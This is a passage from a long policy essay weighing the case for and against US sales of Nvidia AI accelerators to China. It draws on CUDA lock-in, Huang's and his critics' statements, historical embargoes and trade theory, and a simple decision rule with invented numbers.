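Nvidia's loss of customers to Huawei matters more or less depending on what the United States wants to lead in. In a January 2025 order, President Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order didn't define dominance, and people in the chip dispute use the word in at least four senses.

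| Sense of dominance | What one would measure | Likely effect of selling China H200s |
|---|---|---|
| The best models | Scores on tests of ability | Narrows the American lead |
| The most compute | Each country's share of the world's AI chips | Lowers the American share |
| The largest market share | Each company's share of sales | Raises Nvidia's share in China |
| The technical standard | Which chips and software other people build for | Helps Nvidia remain the standard |

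Suppose Nvidia can make 10 million accelerators a year and could sell them all outside China, while Chinese companies make 2 million and sell them all at home. If Nvidia instead sells a million of its chips in China, its share of the Chinese market rises from zero to a third, but its share of the world market stays at 83% because it hasn't made any more chips. The rest of the world's advantage over China in new chips falls from 5:1 to 3:1.

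Other policies involve similar trade-offs. If American developers published the weights of their best models, more people would build on American AI, but Chinese developers could download the same files.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. These principles draw on different senses of dominance, and they conflict whenever chips are scarce. His critics in Congress were more worried about keeping the American lead. Representative John Moolenaar said that Nvidia had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

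### The American-stack argument

Huang describes AI as a stack of five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He thinks American companies should try to win in all five, in China as well as elsewhere. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

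The argument has four premises:

- Developers who use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, tend to stay with it.
- Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models. If they build them on Nvidia's chips, the models will run best on American hardware all over the world.
- The revenue pays for American research.
- A China that depends on American chips has something to lose, which gives Washington leverage.

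### What keeps developers on CUDA

Most AI developers write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls on small programs called kernels to carry out each operation on the chip. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and programmers have been improving kernels for it since. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to replace those kernels, check that the model still gives the same results, and tune the way thousands of chips exchange data.

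It also has to work with software that fewer people have tested. Huang told Patel that when a program fails, developers want to know that the fault is in their own code and not in the vast amount of code beneath it. He expects Nvidia's advantage to grow with use. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he said that more installed chips attract more developers, whose applications then sell more chips.

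Dependence on a chip design can last for decades, as it has with ordinary processors. Intel introduced its x86 design in 1978, and most personal computers still use it, largely because people want to keep running the programs they have. Intel itself failed to replace x86 with a new design, Itanium, in the 2000s. It also spent billions trying to sell x86 chips for phones, where programmers had already settled on Arm, and gave up in 2016.

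But Apple moved its Mac computers from x86 to Arm in about three years, starting in 2020, and gave users a program that translated their old software. Amazon said in 2024 that its own Arm processors made up more than half of the computing capacity it had recently added. Both companies controlled the hardware and much of the software, so they could change the two together, which would have been much harder for millions of separate customers.

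Lock-in also depends on the size of the buyer, and it is weakest for the companies that buy the most chips, which also train the best models. Suppose that switching chips costs a company $200 million in engineers' time and saves it 10% on hardware. A company that spends $10 billion a year on hardware would recover the cost in less than three months. A start-up that spends $20 million would save only $2 million a year, so it would have no reason to switch.

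Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and shortly before Patel's interview it agreed to use several gigawatts' worth of TPUs. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", explaining that Google and Amazon had invested heavily in the company when Nvidia couldn't, and that Anthropic had used their chips in return. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) suggests that demand for TPUs extends beyond one company, since TPU sales contributed to a 103% rise in Google Cloud's revenue.

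Even if Huang is right about Anthropic, his explanation weakens the lock-in premise. It implies that an investor with enough money can get a leading developer to use another chip, and the Chinese government has the money and a strong reason to try. Beijing can also tell China's largest companies what to buy, so a national move away from CUDA might resemble Apple's change more than the slow decisions of millions of computer owners. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips shows that the move is still difficult.

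### Tesla and the iPhone in China

Patel objected that Tesla sold excellent electric cars in China and Apple sold excellent phones there, but neither locked in the market. Chinese companies still learned to make their own. BYD overtook Tesla in worldwide sales of battery-electric cars in 2025.

Huang answered, "We are not a car." A driver can change brands easily, he said, while a programmer who leaves CUDA has to redo a lot of work. That distinguishes Nvidia from Tesla, but less clearly from Apple, whose phones have their own operating system and applications. Apple still sells many phones in China, but much of what Chinese people do on a phone happens inside WeChat, which works on every major brand. Similarly, the more work AI developers can do in PyTorch, which runs on several chips, the less they may depend on CUDA.

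Lock-in also doesn't require licensed sales. Chinese developers use Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls, rented abroad or got from smugglers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be over 1.1 million chips if all were H100s, at 1.3 kilowatts each, which is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling but within its range. If CUDA is hard to leave, these developers will probably keep using it for some time after legal sales stop.

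### Where Chinese models run best

Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He was thinking of a customer in the Middle East or Africa who downloads a free Chinese model and finds that it runs best on Chinese hardware.

Developers can design a model with particular chips in mind. In August 2025, DeepSeek said it had chosen a number format for its V3.1 model to suit the next generation of Chinese chips. A month later, Huawei and Cambricon had software ready to run V3.2-Exp on the day DeepSeek released it. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips support the same kind of format, and V3.2-Exp also ran on Nvidia's chips.

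Patel replied that an open-weight model can run on any accelerator. An engineer who adapts a popular model to a new chip can publish the work, so other users don't have to repeat it. This makes it hard for a developer to tie an open model to one company's hardware. Huang is right that the adapted version may run more slowly, but a customer will compare the speed and price of the whole system. If an Nvidia chip is several times faster, a Chinese model could run poorly by Nvidia's standards and still run better than on Huawei's chip.

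Patel expects that gap to grow as Nvidia moves to more advanced factories and Huawei can't. Huang said that factories matter less than people think, because Blackwell can be up to 50 times as efficient as Hopper even though its transistors are only about 75% better. If so, Huawei could also make large gains without the best factories, but it would catch up that way only if Nvidia stopped improving. For now, Huawei offers little competition outside China, because it can't make enough chips even for its Chinese customers.

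### The lost American telecoms industry

Huang told Patel that policies like export controls had driven the American telecoms industry out of most of the world, so that the United States no longer controls its own networks. He didn't name the policies. No large American company now makes a full range of mobile network equipment, and American operators buy mostly from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

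Export controls are a poor explanation for the decline of American telecoms equipment makers. Lucent, the largest of them, suffered badly when the telecoms boom ended in 2001 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011. American operators had also divided their networks between competing mobile standards, while Europe agreed on one that spread around the world.

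The history of China's telephone network weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the network depended on exchanges from American, European and Japanese companies, including the AT&T business that became Lucent. Huawei started in 1987 as a reseller of imported exchanges, learned to make its own, and later displaced many of the foreign suppliers. Foreign sales didn't prevent a Chinese competitor from emerging, and may have helped Huawei learn the business.

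The comparison does support Huang's warning that a lost industry is expensive to replace. Congress has set aside nearly $5 billion to remove and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in small American networks.

### What the Chinese market is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's November 2026 results give little sign that it would have to cut research if it lost its revenue from China. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, including $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China. At its gross margin of about 75%, those sales left about $1.8 billion for research and everything else. Total operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion, so Nvidia could have paid for all its research many times over without any sales to China. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter.

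Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, give or take 3%, with no data-centre compute revenue from China. Analysts had expected an average of $125.25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. Part of the growth comes from the quarter having 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue would rise 12% for the quarter but only about 4% per week, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Still, the forecast's margin of error, $3.9 billion either way, is larger than the Chinese sales that Nvidia gave up.

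Huang had a much larger market in mind. He told Stratechery in May 2025 that China was worth about $50 billion a year, and that the ban on the H20 had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales. That would be $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 11% of Nvidia's recent revenue, and the Chinese market has probably grown since. Losing that much would matter to shareholders, but it would slow research only if Nvidia were short of money to fund it, which it clearly isn't, given the scale of its share buybacks.

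If spending on AI fell sharply, revenue from a large Chinese market could help Nvidia keep investing in new products. A smaller American chipmaker might need that revenue even in a good year.

### Whether a chip for China is a chip taken from someone else

Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, said in December that demand for the company's chips still exceeded supply, and that cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers were mostly finding other customers, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reports in *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* that Nvidia learned of the remote-access rule the night before it published its results, and still raised its forecast for the following year's growth from 70% to 75%.

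The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA, while Kress expected no effect on total revenue. The two forecasts are compatible if Jefferies counted only the orders the rule would stop and Kress also counted sales to other customers that would replace them.

Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of H200s in stock, and selling those doesn't displace newer chips because it uses no factory time. Making more H200s does take parts that newer chips need, especially memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory. If suppliers could switch freely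 between types of memory, the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 49,000 of the newer B300s, which could do as much 8-bit arithmetic as roughly 120,000 H200s.

Even older chips, such as the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, could probably be sold in other countries. According to Observer, Kress said customers renewing long rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

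Huang thinks no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years. If he is right, a sale to China in 2026 mostly diverts a chip from another customer, but by 2029 Nvidia might be able to sell to China without shorting anyone else. The case for selling would then be stronger in 2029, at least for people who care mainly about the American chip industry.

### When dependence gives the seller power

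In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the classic account of dependence, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways trade affects power. Imports can strengthen a country by giving it goods it needs, which he called the supply effect. Through what he called the influence effect, trade can also give one country power over another, because either government can threaten to stop it. Supporters of denial worry that chips will strengthen China, while supporters of managed sale hope that selling them will give Washington influence over Beijing.

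Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Stopping the trade would have hurt Bulgaria badly and Germany very little. This kind of influence depends on how much the buyer gains from the trade and how slow and painful it would be to find a substitute. Over time, the trade also creates groups in the dependent country that want to keep good relations with the seller.

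A threat to stop selling works only if

*p* × *L* > *D*

where *L* is what the buyer would lose, *p* is the chance, in the buyer's judgment, that the seller will carry out the threat, and *D* is what it would cost the buyer to give in. If the seller needs the revenue, *p* falls. If the buyer builds up stocks or finds another supplier, *L* falls.

This creates a problem for the American-stack argument, because the more revenue the sales bring in, the harder they are to use as leverage. When sales to China are 2% of Nvidia's revenue, the United States would lose little by ending them, so a threat to do so is believable. But China then buys too little to depend on the sales very much. If China bought $50 billion of chips a year, it would depend on them more, but American companies and their shareholders would also fight harder against cutting it off.

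Cutting off chip sales also puts pressure on a country slowly, because the chips it already has keep working. Suppose a country plans to increase its compute by 80% in a year and imports half of the new chips. If the imports stop, its compute grows by only 40%. It ends the year with 22% less compute than it planned, but still more than it started with. Renting out compute would give Washington faster leverage, because the owner of a data centre outside China can shut out a Chinese customer in a day.

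Beijing held back large imports of the H200 because it didn't want to rely more on American technology, according to CNA. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting and turned against the H20 partly because of it, which suggests that announcing the goal of making China dependent makes it harder to achieve.

### The oil embargo of 1941

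Japan imported about four fifths of its oil from the United States in 1940. That year, Washington stopped selling it aviation fuel and scrap iron to pressure Japan over its war in China, but kept selling it other kinds of oil. President Roosevelt feared that a complete embargo would lead Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States. Officials then refused to release any of it for oil, though historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop all oil sales. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Japan had enough oil for roughly 18 months to two years, and the Americans wanted it to withdraw from China as well as Indochina. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to take the oilfields in Southeast Asia.

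The oil embargo on Japan counts against the hope of gaining leverage from chips. The threat was real, and Japan couldn't replace the oil by peaceful means. The embargo failed because Japan's leaders thought giving in would be worse than a war they might lose. In the formula, *L* was enormous but *D* was larger. Japan's shrinking oil stocks also gave it a reason to attack soon, since it would be weaker every month.

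Supporters of denial can instead cite the same events as evidence that sales may fail to restrain a rival and may supply its military. The United States had sold Japan oil for years in the hope of restraining it, and some of that oil fuelled the fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor.

A chip embargo should be less dangerous in one respect than the oil embargo on Japan, because a country that loses its chip imports can still run its navy. The pressure builds more slowly, as the country falls further behind its rival. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would soon be decisive, they might feel some of the urgency that Japan's leaders felt in 1941.

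### China's rare-earth controls

China has similar leverage. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and aircraft. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

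In October Beijing added five more metals to its export controls. It also claimed the right to require licenses for some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does for chips made abroad with American technology. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of companies already subject to them.

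Lutnick said that the return of H20 sales to China in July 2025 was part of the deal on magnets. If so, the United States traded access to chips for something it needed, and China's leverage over magnets proved stronger than America's leverage over chips. Beijing may use that leverage again. The Vanguard USA reported that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the remote-access rule of November 2026, but the ministry did not specify them.

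The rare earth trade is some evidence for managed sale, because it shows that buyers can stay dependent on a supplier even when they know the danger. China restricted rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, but most other countries still depended on China in 2025 because mines and refineries were expensive to build and Chinese supplies were cheap. However, Western governments mostly let companies buy from the cheapest supplier, and Beijing has been much less willing to do that with chips.

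### Ben Thompson's argument about Taiwan

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, has a different reason for wanting China to depend on American chips. TSMC makes most of the best ones in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles. If Chinese companies also rely on those chips, a war that destroyed the factories would hurt China as well as the United States. If Washington cuts China off, losing the factories would mainly hurt the United States, and China might be more tempted to destroy them as AI becomes more important.

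Thompson would therefore sell China chips but restrict the machines for making them. He told Huang that the American policy of limiting chips while allowing sales of equipment was "precisely backwards", and that machines are easier to track than chips. (Washington restricts some equipment too, but Chinese factories have been able to buy a great deal of it.)

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, however, and its leaders would probably decide on war or peace mainly for political reasons. War would also be ruinous for China whatever happened to its chip imports. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by about 17% in the first year, or roughly $3 trillion. Huang's $50 billion a year in chip sales is less than 2% of that. The chips may be worth much more to China than their price, but the comparison suggests that they would seldom change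 the decision.

China also already depends on Taiwan for many other chips, including processors for phones and cars, and American accelerators would add to that dependence. To make a real difference, the United States would have to sell so many accelerators that China's AI industry would suffer badly without them. Sales on that scale would give China much of the compute that supporters of denial want to withhold. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it wouldn't accept that much dependence anyway.

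A more troubling objection is that dependence could make Taiwan more attractive to an attacker, as oil made the Dutch East Indies attractive to Japan. But a chip factory is much harder to take over than an oilfield. TSMC's plants need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and constant help from foreign suppliers, so an invader would probably struggle to keep them running even if it captured them intact.

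Thompson's argument is strongest if Chinese leaders think that AI will be decisive and that they are losing. They might then see destroying Taiwan's chip factories as a way to stop the United States from getting further ahead. The people most convinced by Amodei's case for denial should therefore worry most about such an attack. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which reduces what China could gain from an attack. But as more production moves there, the United States will have less reason to defend Taiwan.

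## Comparing the seller's gain with the rival's gain

A sale usually leaves both sides better off, since otherwise one of them would turn it down. A country's absolute gain is what it gets out of the sale. Its relative gain is its absolute gain minus the other country's. If a shipment of chips is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China (invented numbers), the United States has an absolute gain of 3 and a relative loss of 2.

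Neither measure works well alone. A government that considered only absolute gains would sell a rival anything profitable, even missiles. One that considered only relative gains would refuse a trade that gained it 300 if its rival gained 301.

### When a rival's gain is dangerous

Scholars used to explain the two attitudes as different preferences, one for being well off and the other for being ahead. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the difference to the constraints that states face. He argued that even a state that wants only to be well off has to worry about a rival's gain if the rival could use that gain to attack without unacceptable losses.

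In a simplified example, two countries each have wealth and power of 100, and a trade would raise the seller to 103 and the buyer to 110. Suppose a country can conquer another that is at least 5% weaker and take everything it has. If war costs the attacker 40, the buyer would gain 63 by attacking, so the seller should refuse the trade. If war costs 150, the buyer would lose 47 by attacking, so a seller with the same goal can safely trade and gain 3.

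War between the United States and China would be ruinous for both because they have nuclear weapons, so by this reasoning most Chinese gains from trade shouldn't worry Washington much. If AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Amodei fears, one country could attack the other without being ruined in return. Countries can already spy on and sabotage each other at little risk to themselves, so a Chinese gain in cyber operations matters even if deterrence holds.

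A political scientist's essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), objects to contrasting the two kinds of gain. In its example, the border dispute between India and China, accepting the present line would let China keep what it holds and leave India with less than it wants, even if goodwill follows. When two countries divide a fixed thing, one side's gain is the other's loss. This is true of a lead in AI as well, but not of the revenue from chips.

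Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less when a state has more rivals. In the first example, the United States falls 2 behind China but moves 3 ahead of every country outside the sale. If China were one of four equally important rivals, the United States would gain an average of 1.75 on them. The sale becomes a relative loss only if China accounts for more than 60% of the total weight given to rivals. In AI it probably does, since no other rival of the United States has both leading developers and its own accelerators.

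In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) disputes Snidal's result because he thinks it rests on two inaccurate assumptions. The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in dollars or relative to the size of each economy. If a trade were worth $10 billion to each country, the dollar gap between them would stay the same, but China would gain proportionately more because its economy is smaller.

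In *Trading with the Enemy*, written soon after the Cold War, Liberman (1996) expected that security fears would not hinder trade much. One of his reasons was that alliances shift in a world of several powers, so a state can't count on becoming safer by trading less with a particular rival. That reason is weak for AI, where two countries dominate. He also argued that states must consider how much economic conflict makes a rival more threatening, which still seems right.

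Even in theory, it is hard to say how much more threatening trade makes a rival. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two adversaries in conflict over productive resources. Trade gives each less reason to arm, for any given level of arming by the other. Both end up better off if they have similar resources, but if their resources differ enough, trade can lead one of them to arm more.

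### Why enemies trade during wars

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield (1993) explained why a rival's gains from trade can be dangerous. Trade makes a country more productive, which frees labour and money for its armed forces. Traders ignore this effect, which makes it a security externality. Governments should therefore trade more freely with allies than with adversaries. They studied 80 years of trade, starting in 1905, and found that alliances increased it, especially when the world was divided into two blocs.

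These effects vary widely between countries and products, as Mariya Grinberg argues in *Trade in War*. A rival's government benefits militarily only if it can tax the gains, or buy or seize the goods, and wants to spend the proceeds on weapons. A million dollars' worth of microchips can also do far more for an economy than a million dollars' worth of chairs. Both points are reasons for concern about selling accelerators to China, which has a capable state and a growing military budget.

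Countries often keep trading after they go to war with each other, which suggests that security externalities are not all that matters. *Sleeping with the Enemy* (Barbieri and Levy, 1999) examined seven pairs of countries since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade, though with so few pairs it could have missed moderate effects. *Trading with the Enemy during Wartime* (Levy and Barbieri, 2004) argues that such trade is too common to dismiss as an exception. In a recent example from *The paradox of wartime commerce* (Grinberg, 2026), Russian gas flowed through Ukrainian pipelines for nearly three years after the invasion of February 2022.

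Grinberg explains the pattern with two questions that a government asks about each product. The first, which also arose in Britain's trade during the First World War, is whether the enemy can turn the product into military strength before the war ends. The enemy needs time to agree the deal, ship the goods and manufacture something from them, and also to collect taxes if the state benefits only through tax revenue. The second question is how much revenue the seller would permanently lose by stopping sales. A government may keep selling even a dangerous product if its economy can't do without the trade, unless the war threatens the state's survival.

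The first question requires a forecast, which can be wrong. In 1917 German leaders allowed exporters to sell dyes, including some with military uses, directly to enemy countries at very high prices. They expected unrestricted submarine warfare to end the war within six months, before the buyers could benefit. The war lasted about 21 months after that campaign began. Someone who wants to sell chips because they expect AI to take decades to matter relies on a similar forecast.

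Grinberg doubts that governments can apply the wartime reasoning in peacetime, because a long rivalry has no end date after which the other side's gains stop mattering. An embargo has to continue indefinitely, since the target can catch up once it ends. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a long contest. Supporters of denial who expect AI to be decisive within a few years can answer that an embargo only has to last until then, as it would in a war.

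She also warns that a third party will supply the rival and profit from it. She thinks American chip controls raise China's costs without keeping the technology out, partly because nothing like CoCom binds all the suppliers. This comparison is a little unfair, because the controls already cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Smugglers and companies that rent out chips abroad do fit her warning. But the main alternative supplier is Huawei, a Chinese company, so some of the revenue Nvidia loses goes to the rival itself.

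### A rule for deciding whether to sell

A government can combine these considerations in a simple rule. It should sell if

*B* + *D* > *A* × *V*

where *B* is the commercial gain to the seller's country, *D* is the value of any dependence that the sale creates, *A* is the additional compute the rival gets, after subtracting what it would have obtained anyway, and *V* is the expected harm from each unit of that compute. The earlier calculation for an embargo also counted the trouble and expense of finding replacements. To include that here, subtract it from the left side, because a sale spares the rival that expense.

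The rule counts the rival's profits only indirectly, to the extent that they lead to harm, which is consistent with Powell's argument.

The following numbers are invented. Let *B* + *D* be 10. If AI proves decisive soon, each unit of additional compute does harm of 20, and if it doesn't, harm of 0.5. Call the probability of the first outcome *p*. The expected harm per unit is then

*V* = 20*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 19.5*p*

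If the sale adds 5 units of compute, the harm is 2.5 + 97.5*p*, which is less than 10 only when *p* is below about 8%. If it adds 1 unit, selling is right for any *p* below about 49%.

| Additional compute (*A*) | Selling is right if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | never right |

Two people who put the chance that AI will be decisive soon at 10% and 40% should both sell if *A* is 1 and both refuse if *A* is 5. Whether China can replace the chips therefore matters as much as whether AI will be decisive, though people in the dispute argue more passionately about the second question.

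The weakest estimate is the harm if AI is decisive. If it were 200 instead of 20, a sale with an *A* of 1 would be justified only if *p* were below about 5%. Anyone who refuses nearly every sale because they think the harm is that large should also be willing to pay enormous sums to stop smuggling and guard model weights, which gives one way to test that belief.

### Whether Huang contradicts himself

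In his April interview with Patel, Huang said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better, and also that China would do the same things without Nvidia. Patel asked, "How can both of those things be true at the same time?" Huang replied, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

Huang is right that the two claims are compatible. Chinese companies can buy Huawei's chips when they can't get Nvidia's and still prefer Nvidia's. The claims may also be about different times, since China could need Nvidia's chips in 2026 but not in 2032.

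But if Nvidia's chips are better, Huawei's don't fully replace them, so *A* is above zero. Patel pressed this point, saying that better chips mean more compute. Huang at first denied this and said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. But being easier to program can also mean more usable compute. If a developer gets 35% of the rated speed out of an Nvidia chip but only 25% out of a Huawei chip with the same rating, the Nvidia chip does 40% more useful work.

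Huang then dropped his denial and said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" This is a better answer because he concedes that *A* is positive and moves the argument to whether *B* + *D* is larger than the harm.

Another tension in his case is harder to resolve. He treats *A* as small because Huawei can replace Nvidia's chips, and *D* as large because Chinese developers find it hard to leave Nvidia. But the more easily China can switch, the smaller both should be. Suppose that in the worked example China can replace half of the chips, which makes *A* 5, and that *B* is 6 and *D* is 4. Selling is then right only if *p* is below about 49%. If China can replace 90%, *A* falls to 1, but *D* should fall too, to perhaps 0.8, and the threshold drops to about 32%.

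A supporter of sales can escape this if one kind of replacement can happen without the other. China might be able to make enough chips to replace the compute while developers elsewhere still prefer software that runs on Nvidia's chips. Or Huang could drop the claim about dependence and argue from revenue alone, which would be simpler but less ambitious.

### How near superintelligence is

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, proposed an influential way to sort out these disagreements in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to build the best models. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

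Their answers on export controls vary a great deal. They discuss the controls specifically in the four worlds where China is racing:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Nearly useless if China has its own alternative to American compute, otherwise a way to buy time |
| AI stays limited and uneven | Still valuable for slowing China | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American systems |

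In the rule, the first question mainly determines *V*. The second affects both factors. If China can make equivalent chips, *A* is small, and if it can steal or distil American models, withholding chips prevents less harm. The third affects what China would do with more compute, since a country that isn't racing may use it for shopping recommendations and customer service.

A month later, Brookings answered the first of these questions by claiming that superintelligence was no longer close. It used this claim to defend President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales, which Sullivan had called "nuts". It cited the historian Chris Miller, who thinks officials imposed the original 2022 controls because they believed more computing power would keep producing better AI. It also argued that the controls weren't very effective, pointing to GLM-5, a capable model that the Chinese developer Zhipu built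 with domestic chips.

With the invented numbers, the reply works if *A* is 5 and *p* has fallen below 8%. Someone could put the chance of superintelligence in the next few years that low, even after the later gains on ARC-AGI-3.

The harder problem for the reply is that it treats superintelligence as the only possible justification for strict controls. Sullivan and Feldman think controls would still be valuable without it, as long as China was racing and catching up was hard. This assumes that ordinary AI can help a rival harm its enemies by more than the 0.5 in the example. If that number were 3, because of cyberattacks and better weapons, a sale with an *A* of 5 would do 5 × 3 = 15 in harm and be a mistake even if *p* were zero.

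Because a chip lasts for years, a government should also consider the chance that AI becomes decisive at any point in the chip's working life, not only whether that is imminent. If the chance is 3% in each of the next five years, it is about 14% over the whole period. When *A* is 5, a government that looked only at the first year would sell, and one that considered all five years would refuse. The 14% figure overstates the risk from selling, because a chip matters less in its fifth year than in its first.

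Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, then check how badly a policy would turn out in the others. This advice is sensible, but it can favour refusing to sell if officials check only the worlds where selling looks dangerous. They should also consider the world in which AI stays limited, Huawei grows rich in a protected market and American companies have to compete with it everywhere.

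### What can be undone

One of Sullivan and Feldman's tests is whether the government can reverse a policy if its forecast proves wrong. Both selling chips and refusing to sell them are hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a chip from a Chinese data centre, and a company that has lost a market may not get it back.

A chip shipment's effect fades as China's total compute grows. If that total doubles every year, a shipment that adds 4% today will equal only 0.5% of it after three years. But by then a developer may have used the chips to train a model, publish its weights and learn how to build the next one, and these results last longer than the hardware.

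Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market has been partly reversible so far, since Chinese companies rushed to order H200s when they had the chance. But Nvidia has lost the Chinese government's confidence, which is harder to recover. The factories that Huawei's suppliers build and the engineers they train will also still be there if the US lifts its restrictions.

A government that expects to learn more soon has a reason to wait. With the same invented numbers, *A* at 5 and *p* at 5%, selling now brings 10 and does expected harm of 7.4, for a net gain of 2.6. If the government could find out for certain within a year whether AI will be decisive, it would refuse to sell in the 5% of cases where it will be. It would sell in the other 95%, where the harm is only 2.5. Waiting is then better unless the delay reduces the 10 from selling by more than about 47%.

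This makes refusal look more attractive than the basic rule does, but waiting a year is unlikely to settle the question. Supporters of sales can fairly say that Washington has been waiting since 2022 and that people still disagree about AI. If each year brings another reason to wait, the seller loses the market permanently without anyone having decided to give it up. Selling is also less of a commitment than it seems, because a government that allows this year's shipment can stop next year's.

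Which loss matters more depends on how long the contest lasts, because nobody can undo the delivery of chips in a short contest or the loss of the market in a long one.

### The Nene engine

Britain made a sale of this kind in 1946. Rolls-Royce's Nene was one of the most powerful jet engines in the world. Clement Attlee's Labour government, hoping for better relations and more trade, let the company sell the Soviet Union a few dozen Nenes and smaller Derwents. Soviet factories were already making copies of captured German jet engines, but those had less than half the Nene's thrust.

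Soviet engineers took the Nene apart, copied it and improved it. Their copy powered the MiG-15 fighter, which first flew in December 1947. MiG-15s appeared over Korea in November 1950, about four years after the sale. They outclassed most of the opposing jets, including British-built Meteors flown by Australians. The United States had to send its best fighter, the F-86 Sabre, and in late 1951 it stopped sending B-29 bombers on daylight raids.

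The sale looks like a clear mistake under the rule. *B* was the price of a few dozen engines, and Rolls-Royce later failed to get royalties on the copies. *D* was close to zero because the Soviet Union depended on Rolls-Royce only until it could make the engine itself. *A* was very large because it includes the copies, and Soviet factories built more than 10,000 MiG-15s. In the worked example, a government should refuse to sell when *A* is 20 or more, even if it is sure there will be no decisive contest.

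The case is less damning if judged by what ministers knew. The Soviet Union had been an ally a year earlier, and nobody was planning for a war in Korea. Soviet engineers would also have built a comparable engine eventually, so the sale saved them time, though it is hard to say how much. The MiG-15 did not decide the war either, which ended close to where it had started. But ministers could have foreseen that the Soviet Union would copy the engine, since it was already copying German ones.

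Copying is also where the comparison with chips is weakest. A good engineering team could learn how to make a Nene by taking one apart, but it would learn much less about making an H200 that way, because the hard part is building TSMC's factories and the machines inside them. A shipment of 10,000 H200s adds at most 10,000 chips' worth of compute. The warning from the Nene applies better to chipmaking equipment, which produces more chips, or to model weights, which anyone who has them can copy.

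*A* depends on how far a product is ahead of the buyer's best, and how far it is behind the seller's best is a poor guide to that. When the British government approved the Nene's sale, British engineers were already moving on to a different type of jet engine, and within a few years the Nene was out of date in Britain. It was still far better than anything the Soviet Union had. The same distinction matters for the common argument that the H200 is safe to sell because it is two generations behind Nvidia's best.

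## Licensing rules between a ban and free sale

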